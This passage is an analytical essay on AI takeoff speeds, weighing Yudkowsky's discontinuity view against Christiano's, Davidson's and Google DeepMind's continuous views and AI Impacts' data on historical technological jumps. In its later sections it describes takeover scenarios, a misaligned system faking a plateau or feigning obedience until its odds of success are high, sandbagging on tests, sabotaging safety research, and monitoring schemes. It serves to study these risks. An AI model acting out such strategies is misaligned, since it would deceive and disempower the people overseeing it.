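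Yudkowsky uses the reactor to show that a tiny, smooth change in a cause can turn a process that dies out into one that runs away, not to claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. An AI system that could improve itself by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers would be like the reactor that doubles every tenth of a second. If it had to wait for someone to build a chip factory, it would be more like Fermi's slower reactor.

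In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as optimisation power (the skilled effort that goes into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If effort doubles and recalcitrance halves, progress becomes four times as fast. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post about the book, explains that Bostrom expects effort to surge after a "crossover", when much of it comes from the AI system itself. He also expects recalcitrance to fall, so he thinks a fast or medium takeoff is likely.

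Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and a medium takeoff as one that lasts months or years. According to David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), intelligence in one of Bostrom's models doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Only the end of that curve looks like a jump. Somebody watching from the start would have more than a year's notice, so a medium takeoff fits the fast continuous view about as well as the discontinuity view.

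Thorstad doubts that growth like this would last. He recalls a 1960 model of world population, also hyperbolic, that went to infinity in 2026. One reader of *Superintelligence 6* found the case for low recalcitrance weak because it relied mainly on spare hardware and existing material that a system could absorb. The reader argued that each could give only a single boost, and that researchers had probably used up both already.

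The economist Robin Hanson objects for a different reason. He thinks no single system could pull so far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky on this question ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). In Yudkowsky's summary, which Hanson had not confirmed, the objection is based on economic history. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades because a great many people each made a tiny contribution. The first AI systems as capable as humans would join an economy of seven billion people and speed it up gradually. AI research would still depend much more on the rest of the world than on any one system's work on itself. Hanson does expect the economy to eventually grow fast enough to double in somewhere between a month and a year.

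Yudkowsky answers that all past growth came from brains that nobody could improve. People never used the gains from farming, science and computers to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think. An AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself, so its growth should be much steeper. This is a good reason not to infer AI's future growth rate from past economic growth. It is a weaker answer to the point about a single system, because other AI systems could improve themselves in the same ways.

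### Chimpanzees and the missing piece

Some people expect a jump even without self-improvement, because of how humans evolved. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times as large, and the brains of human ancestors grew gradually. Yet humans have walked on the moon, while chimpanzees have nothing resembling engineering. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws on this comparison. It argues that intelligence has at least one threshold past which a small addition makes an enormous practical difference, and that AI will probably cross one too.

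Yudkowsky also thinks people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They picture a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, when both fit within a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. An AI system that moved up this range steadily would seem stupid for a very long time, then go from village idiot to Einstein in perhaps a month. Yudkowsky doubts that AI would improve so steadily, but the example shows how people could perceive steady progress as a sudden jump.

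Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects progress to be fast but continuous, replies that evolution did not select for the things humans are now so good at. AI Impacts makes the same point. Selection favored individuals who did well physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard humans may not have been unusually far ahead of earlier hominids. If someone had bred apes for engineering from the start, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains could probably have become engineers, though somewhat worse ones than humans. AI companies do select for useful abilities, so they should build similarly intermediate systems along the way.

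But companies can only find intermediate systems if such systems are possible. According to the If Anyone Builds It page, human ability may have jumped when the last of several necessary factors became good enough. AI might similarly lack only long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and become far more capable once somebody supplied it. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's research group was then called, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight. If the computers were already in place when the insight came, its discoverers could use it at full scale almost immediately.

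Language models have weakened the simplest version of the chimpanzee argument. The If Anyone Builds It page estimates that they grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in GPT-2 to perhaps 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is equivalent to repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzee to human five or six times, and it brought large gains without a takeoff. The page also concedes that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. An unknown missing piece could still cause a sudden jump, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is.

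### Why the first attempt has to work

According to *Continuity Assumptions*, people who expect a jump think that AI systems before it can't reason far outside their training, deceive people competently or kill everyone, but also can't do much to solve alignment, and that systems after it can do all of these things. Engineers usually learn from weak or faulty versions of a technology, but if these people are right, a safety method that worked on every earlier AI system might fail on the first really dangerous one.

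Yudkowsky's example is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and then pursue it as a goal. A weak system could only get people to smile by pleasing them, so its tests would go well. A superintelligence with the same goal would have more ways to achieve it, and might do so by filling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

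The argument about the first critical attempt starts from the premise that, at some level of ability, an AI system could kill or permanently overpower everyone. Tests on weaker systems cannot directly show what a system would do with that option, because weaker systems don't have it. If the first system that has it is misaligned, nobody will be able to correct the mistake, so developers have to get alignment right the first time.

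Suppose a safety method has an independent 80 percent chance of working at each attempt. If developers can recover from two failures, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, but if they cannot recover from any, the chance of failure is 20 percent.

One commenter on the essay *Continuity Assumptions* points out that this argument does not strictly require a jump. Even if AI improves smoothly, a system could one day be able to kill everyone when the slightly weaker system from the day before was not. The author replies that society could try to stay on a path where no single AI system ever has that ability. A jump would make that path much harder to follow.

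A sudden jump might come with little or no warning. Vinge thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers, who might believe they were only adjusting a few settings. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Yudkowsky's takeoff as lasting between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point.

The same commenter imagines a researcher who invents a new learning algorithm and uses it to train a system. The system reaches a preschool child's level in 24 hours and superintelligence in the next 24. The commenter considers this timeline unrealistic and expects the second step to take a year or two, but thinks even that would be too little time to solve hard safety problems while competitors kept going. The essay's author answers that sensible developers would stop at about human level. Another commenter worries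 that a misaligned system could fake a plateau at that level until it had become much stronger.

### One project pulls ahead

A jump could also give one project a decisive lead, enough of an advantage to overpower everyone else. If capability grew tenfold a year, a project one month ahead of its closest rival would have a system about 21 percent more capable than the rival's. If capability doubled every day, the same lead would make the system about a billion times more capable.

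According to the blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, recursive self-improvement could widen such a lead. Rivals might not notice the early stages, because the process might need few outside resources.

Yudkowsky describes how a system might turn this advantage into physical power. It improves its software, buys or steals computing power, and learns to predict the structure of proteins. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is not generally intelligent, became very good at predicting protein structures in 2020, so that step did not require a superintelligence. Building the factories would be much harder, and nobody knows how much slow experimentation even a superintelligence would need.

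*How far can AI jump* argues that a small group could take over the world with AI only by making one very large jump, and that no human invention has produced a jump that big. But humans did overtake most other species, which is one reason the comparison between humans and chimpanzees matters so much to people who fear a decisive lead.

Good foresaw part of this problem in 1962. He wanted only one of these machines to exist eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. A decisive lead would be dangerous even if researchers had solved alignment, since nobody could restrain the people who controlled the leading system.

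### Solving alignment first, or not building

People who expect a jump rank the risks in almost the reverse order from Narayanan and Kapoor, with misalignment first and a decisive lead second. Fraud, unemployment and inequality matter less to them, because weak AI would have only a short time to cause these harms before strong AI arrived.

Yudkowsky concluded in 2006 that researchers had to solve alignment before anyone built human-level AI, and that laying the foundations would take years. He rejected any plan that relied on monitoring a system against its will, rewriting it or controlling its rewards, because a much smarter system might defeat all of these. He considered it indispensable that the system not want to do harm. In Yudkowsky's view, the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor favour cannot make a misaligned superintelligence safe.

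He also argued that people should prepare for a jump even though it might not happen. If AI developed slowly, the alignment work would still be useful, whereas a plan designed for slow development could fail catastrophically in a jump. This is a persuasive reason to start early, but a less persuasive reason to discount evidence from weaker systems, because experiments on them are the main way to find out whether an alignment method works.

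If researchers can't solve alignment in time, the remaining option is not to build superintelligence. Vinge thought this was hopeless because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that anyone who banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. In 2006, Yudkowsky took a similar view of restrictions on supercomputers, since laptops would eventually become as powerful. He has since changed his mind, and his book with Soares calls for an international halt.

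The If Anyone Builds It page maintains that superintelligence would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, so the book's case for a halt does not depend on a sudden jump. Thresholds matter to the argument mainly because they could leave people much less time to act.

### What they expect to see beforehand

Vinge expected some signs that a singularity was approaching. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work, and radical ideas would spread faster. He thought new ideas had once taken decades to reach the wider culture but took about eighteen months by 1993. These signs would be just as likely to precede fast continuous progress, so they cannot show that a jump is coming.

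In *Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky predicted a long period that would look uneventful, with researchers adding computers and adjusting code, before a breakthrough set off rapid self-improvement.

The If Anyone Builds It page argues that steady progress can precede a sudden jump, as it did in Fermi's reactor. Each time Fermi pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled, until one more pull made it climb without stopping. Fermi knew in advance which pull would do this because he understood neutrons. Nobody understands intelligence that well, so nobody can tell how close current systems are to a threshold. The page therefore sees little reassurance in the research group METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown along a fairly steady exponential curve.

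But a reactor gives some warning to anyone who can measure k. By the formula above, when k rises from 0.9 to 0.99, each improvement leads to ten times as many improvements in total as before. If AI research were approaching a similar threshold, staff at AI companies should see their systems' advances set off longer and longer chains of further advances. Outsiders might never hear about this, though, and there would be no such warning if the jump came from a single new idea.

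Smooth progress can also count against the discontinuity view. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent probability to the hypothesis that a jump has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, and 50 percent to the hypothesis that no jump will ever happen. Under the first hypothesis, the chance of ten years without a jump is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). After ten smooth years, this person should therefore lower the probability of that hypothesis from 50 to about 26 percent.

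Some people think a jump can happen only near a threshold that AI has not yet reached. They can reply that those ten years should hardly change anyone's mind. But by the same reasoning, surprises below the threshold, such as AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, give their view little support.

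## The case for fast progress without a jump

People who hold the fast continuous view agree with Yudkowsky that AI could transform the world within a few years. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they also think people will be able to watch it happening and respond. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) illustrates this view with one type of image generator, which made poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Each paper improved slightly on the last and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead of the others.

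### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The argument has two premises. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good version, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI system would affect the world almost as much. If both are true, the worse version will arrive first and change the world before the better one exists. Christiano thinks the history of technology mostly supports this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

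He applies the same reasoning to the usual explanations for a jump. Before an AI system improves itself very quickly, a weaker one will improve itself more slowly. Before a company gets a dramatic result by scaling up a model, somebody will have got a less dramatic result from a smaller one. He sees no particular reason to think AI depends on one missing insight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises his reply to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, though its author became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

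Christiano mainly disagrees with people who expect a jump about what the world will look like before superintelligence. He thinks weaker AI will probably have changed it radically by then, while they imagine a fairly ordinary world in which one project is about to become overwhelmingly powerful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

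Christiano also proposed a test. If he is right, world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent annual growth, roughly six times the recent rate, so people would notice. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checks estimates of past output for the same pattern, in which output doubles over some period before it first doubles in a quarter of that time. It finds only two exceptions, both before 3000 BC. The earlier one coincided roughly with the start of farming, and the data for that period are sparse.

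*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show a flaw in Christiano's test. Suppose that AI can fully replace human workers, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that rise began, AI output was 100/81, or about 1.2, so the total had grown from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling. The test therefore counts this as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would grow by about 12 percent over four years and then double in the next one.

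Yudkowsky disputed the second premise in 2021, arguing that a system with 95 percent of the design of a powerful one may have almost none of its effect. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it succeeded, but being close was of no practical use. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go.

He also expects institutions to hold back the economic effects of weaker AI. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI system that designed one in an hour would change little. World output could therefore stay on its old trend until a system arrived that could get around the institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar observation about bottlenecks to argue that there will be plenty of time.

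If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, economic statistics are a poor warning sign. This is a good objection to Christiano's test, but it is weaker against his argument, because AI could have large effects inside AI companies or on computer security long before it affected world output.

### Davidson's three years

Tom Davidson quantified the fast continuous view in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers earn about half of it, so AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year, a fifth of workers'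 earnings.

Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He guessed that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. If AI did none of the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and growing 10,000-fold would take eight years. A more careful model of human investment raised this to 12 years, and letting AI do a growing share of the research cut it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median result was 2.9 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do every cognitive task.

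In a discussion of the report, Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest. No point on it is much higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the face is still too steep to ski down safely.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared some of Davidson's inputs with real data, along with those of Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Davidson had extended. Both came close on companies' spending and the price of computing power. But they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, and it improved by about 200 percent, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model predicts AI that can do all cognitive tasks in about 2030, where his original median was 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) similarly reports that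 updated versions of Davidson's model give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Faster growth shortens the takeoff too. Effective compute takes a little over seven years to grow 10,000-fold at 3.6-fold a year, but just under four years at 10.7-fold a year, even if AI does none of the research.

The three-year figure remains untested, since AI has not yet gone from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model, and that its output depends mostly on uncertain guesses about how quickly and how completely AI can automate research. The model also can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky. Davidson showed that a takeoff could be very fast without a jump, but he didn't show that there will be no jump, because he assumed from the start that capabilities improve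 continuously with research effort.

More recent forecasts give similar or shorter periods, although they start from a later point. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 years from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives median estimates for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence of about one year from Daniel Kokotajlo and about two from his colleague Eli Lifland. Lifland had earlier given a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three years, so he considered a much longer takeoff quite possible.

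### Google DeepMind's four claims

Google DeepMind has based a safety plan on the fast continuous view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes four claims to support approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data.

Researchers who expect fast progress without a jump note that large jumps have historically been rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Their explanation is that such work splits into many smaller problems. If every problem must be solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others holding back progress. If one solution can substitute for another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and a single contribution rarely changes the total much. People also tend to find the easy improvements first.

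They next claim that general AI capabilities have not jumped so far. They cite researchers who predicted models' average scores on broad collections of tests from the scores of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. The predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. An error that size is large when deciding whether a model is safe, but it is much smaller than the leap from helpless to expert described by people who expect a jump. Another group predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power.

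Individual skills are less predictable, but the third claim is that they rarely jump dramatically. The researchers searched for cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent accuracy in one step, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a test that its designers had chosen because it was hard for language models. Both jumps followed roughly a tenfold or greater increase in training compute, which is an unusually large step between models.

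Scoring methods can also make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten words and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each word right 80 percent of the time scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. At 95 percent per word, it scores about 60 percent. Some researchers are wary of relying too heavily on this explanation, because users usually care about the whole answer, and people may find the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them.

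The fourth and last claim is that specific arguments for a future jump are weak. The researchers take most seriously the argument that AI could cross a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many new abilities possible at once. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only if the model is above a certain size. But the average performance of models that reason this way still rises smoothly with size. The researchers conclude that thresholds will probably matter little, since other technologies also have them but rarely jump. The fourth claim therefore depends partly on the first, which makes the four claims together weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

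Two gaps remain. If developers abandoned today's methods for something entirely different, past trends would be little help in predicting the new systems, and the researchers accept that they would have to rethink their plan. Astral Codex Ten's review found that no such change had happened by 2026. Second, somebody outside the company could discover a way to get much more out of a model that millions of people already use, suddenly giving those users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

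### Which risks can wait

If capabilities rise smoothly with inputs, a safety method only has to work on the systems that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, rather than on an arbitrarily capable system. Developers can test and replace the method as they go. Google DeepMind's safety plan, for example, covers AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

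This helps with what the researchers call the evidence dilemma. Developers cannot wait for a catastrophe before deciding how to prevent it. But if they design protections before anyone knows how a dangerous capability will work, the protections may be useless or even harmful. The researchers therefore address risks that could follow from foreseeable improvements now and postpone those that seem to require more distant advances.

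They cover misuse, AI agents, AI systems with ideas that people struggle to understand, and AI that does the same kinds of research as human scientists. They postpone the risks of AI that edits its own internal parameters, the new risks that superintelligence would bring, and "goal drift", in which a system learns so much while in use that its goals change and its safety training no longer applies. In 2025 they judged that models were still much too poor at this kind of learning for goal drift to be a pressing danger, and recommended continuing to measure it so that developers would notice when that changed.

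A developer can safely postpone work on a risk only if it knows which ability to watch, measures it often enough, and has time to design a protection after the measurement starts to rise. With a jump, all three conditions could fail at once. The researchers acknowledge that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to replacing all human work, they would very likely have missed some major problem. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the paper's assumptions but calls the assumption that no such jump will happen "scary as all hell".

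Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a jump in case one happens would avoid this dependence, but the preparation may take too long. The Google DeepMind researchers think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Methods with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready by then, so the researchers favour protections that a company could add to its existing models at short notice. They still want others to work on the slower methods. This division of labour is reasonable, provided somebody funds the slower work.

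### Smooth in effort, sudden in time

The researchers describe a weak point in the plan, which is that approximate continuity could hold even while AI-driven research made capabilities jump in calendar time. Suppose a company has prepared for the next three tenfold increases in effective compute. Its preparations will last three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but less than four months if AI then makes progress ten times as fast. Even if the company forecast perfectly what each increase would bring, it would have to design, test and install the next set of protections in a tenth of the time.

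The researchers propose using AI to speed up safety research too. If AI also does much of the risk analysis and preparation, a jump in calendar time will look like ordinary progress when plotted against the amount of that work done. They expect safety research to speed up largely by itself at first, because AI is getting better at tasks that both safety and capabilities research need, such as running experiments and creating data. They can't predict which kind of research will benefit more in the longer term.

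Safety research could fall behind capabilities research if AI can automate less of it. If AI does 90 percent of the work in capabilities research ten times as fast as before, and people do the other 10 percent at the old speed, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the original time, so the research becomes about 5.3 times as fast. If AI can do only half of safety research, perhaps because people insist on checking the conclusions, the job takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, and the research becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Capabilities research would then speed up almost three times as much as safety research, even though both used the same AI systems.

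Companies can correct for this by giving safety a larger share of their resources. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a company at full speed as using half of its computing power for capabilities research and 5 percent for safety, so the company could shift some from one to the other. But more computing power would not speed up legislatures, courts or the training of hospital staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks apply to protective institutions as much as to the economy, and a plan that depends on AI-assisted research inside a company does not remove them.

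### Learning from each generation

If each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can use one generation to help oversee the next. For example, Google DeepMind researchers suggest having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge can catch flaws they might otherwise miss. For everyday monitoring, a cheap model could check everything and pass the most suspicious cases to a more capable one.

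Eventually AI systems might do most of the work of aligning their successors, which the researchers call bootstrapping. This requires the earlier system to be properly aligned. Restricting a misaligned system's access and monitoring it may stop it from causing a disaster, but won't make it try its best at safety research, and people may struggle to tell when it has sabotaged that research. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents a more hopeful case, in which judging alignment research is much easier than doing it and fairly narrow AI systems can help. One reader doubted that people could still judge the work once AI became smarter than them.

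The same essay argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and regulators can respond to something they have seen. Developers could also test each new model on tasks that involve deceiving its overseers. If progress is continuous, the first attempts at deception should be clumsy, and developers could show them to sceptics.

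*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* expects AI failures in a world without a jump to look more like a bad product launch than a sudden takeover. The outcome could still be harmful. Western European countries conquered much of the world with rifles that improved only a little each decade, so a country or company could gain enormous power over others through gradual improvements. People could also gradually lose their influence over events and their understanding of them, even if almost every individual AI system were aligned. Google DeepMind's paper leaves out harms like this, for which no single person or system is to blame.

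Yudkowsky objects that small failures may not resemble the one that matters, because smooth growth in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. If a misaligned system would lose 19 times as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one, it will act against its overseers only when its chance of success is above 95 percent. A small gain in ability that raises this chance from 94 to 96 percent would then take it from perfect obedience to an attempted takeover. Before that point, it will avoid any misbehaviour its overseers can detect, and they may take this as a sign that its training worked.

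The reply is that such a calculation requires good judgement, which weaker systems lack, so some of them are likely to overestimate their chances and get caught. Each new system would also face monitors that were only slightly less capable than itself. Developers also do not have to wait for a system to misbehave. Google DeepMind researchers recommend tests in which a team trains or instructs a model to cause simulated harm and then checks whether the safeguards stop it. These tests measure what a system could do if it tried, so they can reveal danger in one that has behaved perfectly so far.

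This is a good answer as long as the model shows its full ability in the test. A model that recognised the test and held back would look weaker than it was, and developers would need to examine its internal workings to find out. In 2025 the researchers wrote that methods for doing this were not yet good enough. Until they are, a long record of small, manageable failures is weaker evidence about systems that wait for an opportunity to misbehave than about careless ones.

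## Whether past technologies advanced in jumps

Christiano's argument and Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, both depend partly on the claim that technology has rarely advanced in large jumps. The most systematic evidence comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers spent about five years looking for exceptions.

They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched for pictures of abrupt graphs, which gave them about 90 candidate jumps. For each one they investigated, they looked for data on something measurable, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. They often found none, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

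AI Impacts compared each advance with the trend up to that point. The researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly followed another curve, and leaned towards exponential growth in ambiguous cases. After two surprisingly fast advances in a row, they usually treated the faster pace as a new trend, so later advances at that pace no longer counted as jumps.

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years of progress. Twelve, or 32 percent, contained a jump that was both large (at least 100 years of progress) and robust (clearly outside the earlier trend). Ten events caused all of these large, robust jumps.

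| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
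| Paris Gun (German artillery) | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | About 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | About 6,800 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
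| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Several famous inventions do not appear as jumps in the historical data. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. The printing press mainly sped up the growth of European book production, which went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on just two years of competition results.

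### Nuclear weapons

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures explosives by relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT in kilograms that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Early gunpowder, in about 800 AD, had a relative effectiveness of 0.5, and the best explosive in 1942 had one of 1.85. That 3.7-fold increase over 1,142 years averages about 0.115 percent a year, a rate at which effectiveness doubles every 605 years.

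The atomic bomb of 1945 scored about 4,500, or 2,432 times the 1942 record. That increase equals 11.25 doublings, which would have taken about 6,805 years at the old rate. The bomb came three years after the last record, so it was about 6,800 years ahead of the earlier trend.

On a linear trend, the same leap would equal about 3.8 million years. An exponential trend that leaves out gunpowder gives a little over 3,000 years. These figures are too rough to take literally, but they are all far above 100 years.

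The result is very different for cost, where AI Impacts found no sign that nuclear weapons were suddenly cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. One more atomic bomb in 1946 cost $16,750 per ton of explosive power (about $335 million for 20,000 tons). Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, about $20 billion, among the nine bombs built by then raises that to $111,000 a ton. The TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the true gap was smaller. Nuclear weapons did become more cost-effective quickly, but over several years. The forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100, they were about ten times as cost-effective as firebombing.

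A military planner who tracked only cost would have missed that one aircraft could now destroy a city. For a risk assessment, the right metric is the one most closely connected to the harm, and people don't yet agree on which metric that is for AI.

Nuclear weapons are also weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than they seem. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that his comparison concerns the chain reaction in a reactor. But explosive power jumped mostly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones.

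AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests nuclear weapons as a closer parallel. They were apparently already worth building when people discovered they were possible, so the United States spent huge sums on them almost immediately. Discovering the missing insight that the Singularity Institute imagined could have the same effect in AI.

### Thresholds and changes of pace

Some jumps happened because gradual progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909, but no aircraft could cross the Atlantic nonstop until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When one first did, in 1919, aircraft were about four times as fast as the record-holding ships, so the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped.

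The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A missile that coasts most of the way must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, a speed hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. Grace observed in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that anyone following rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this jump. AI might likewise improve steadily at planning, using software and noticing its own mistakes, yet be unable to run a long project until the weakest of these skills was good enough. Developers who measured the skills separately would have some warning.

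Jumps were most common in metrics that mattered less. Product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job contained a large jump. The huge Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds, and the long-range Paris Gun was accurate enough only to hit a city. This fits Christiano's view that competition smooths progress on things people want. However, six trends are very few, and some jumps, such as those from the telegraph and nuclear weapons, certainly mattered.

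Progress may also speed up after a jump. The rate of improvement changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace thinks this pattern is important but needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress soon afterwards.

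Progress can speed up enormously without any jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, annual gains in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour. But the new records came so close together that no single one was ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records.

### From the base rate to AI

In a 2018 review, AI Impacts starts from the "extremely low base rate" of large jumps and asks whether anything about AI should raise it. One argument is that once developers have one human-level system, they can run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one already running on the same machines. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, but people have discovered many simple things and jumps have still been rare.

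A third argument for expecting a jump is that a system good enough to replace a person at every part of a job will be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts replies that people can use the system for those parts before it can do the whole job, as drivers did with satellite navigation. On the intelligence explosion, it replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. It concludes that no known argument justifies expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, but it treats the question as open.

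The base rate excludes metrics that start at zero, because the first instance of anything new, such as the first scooter of a new brand, is infinitely far ahead of a flat trend at zero. AI could gain an ability that no machine has had before, and a metric for that ability would start at zero too. AI Impacts expects that any such ability important enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in something people already measured, such as how well they can turn resources into profit.

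The later study found that large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent a year per trend, or about 1 percent a decade, but made up 14 percent of all progress. "Extremely low" is therefore a poor description of its findings. The 14 percent is more relevant to whether human-level AI will arrive in a jump, because it concerns how a given level of progress arrives. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than the researchers had previously thought.

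Even so, the study cannot show how common jumps are in technology generally, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. The trends also overlap, and the Pyramid of Djoser alone accounts for three of the twelve with a large, robust jump. But counting areas instead of trends raises the share with such a jump from 32 to about 43 percent (nine of 21 areas). The selection problem can also affect later research, and a reader of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that its cases came largely from the same study.

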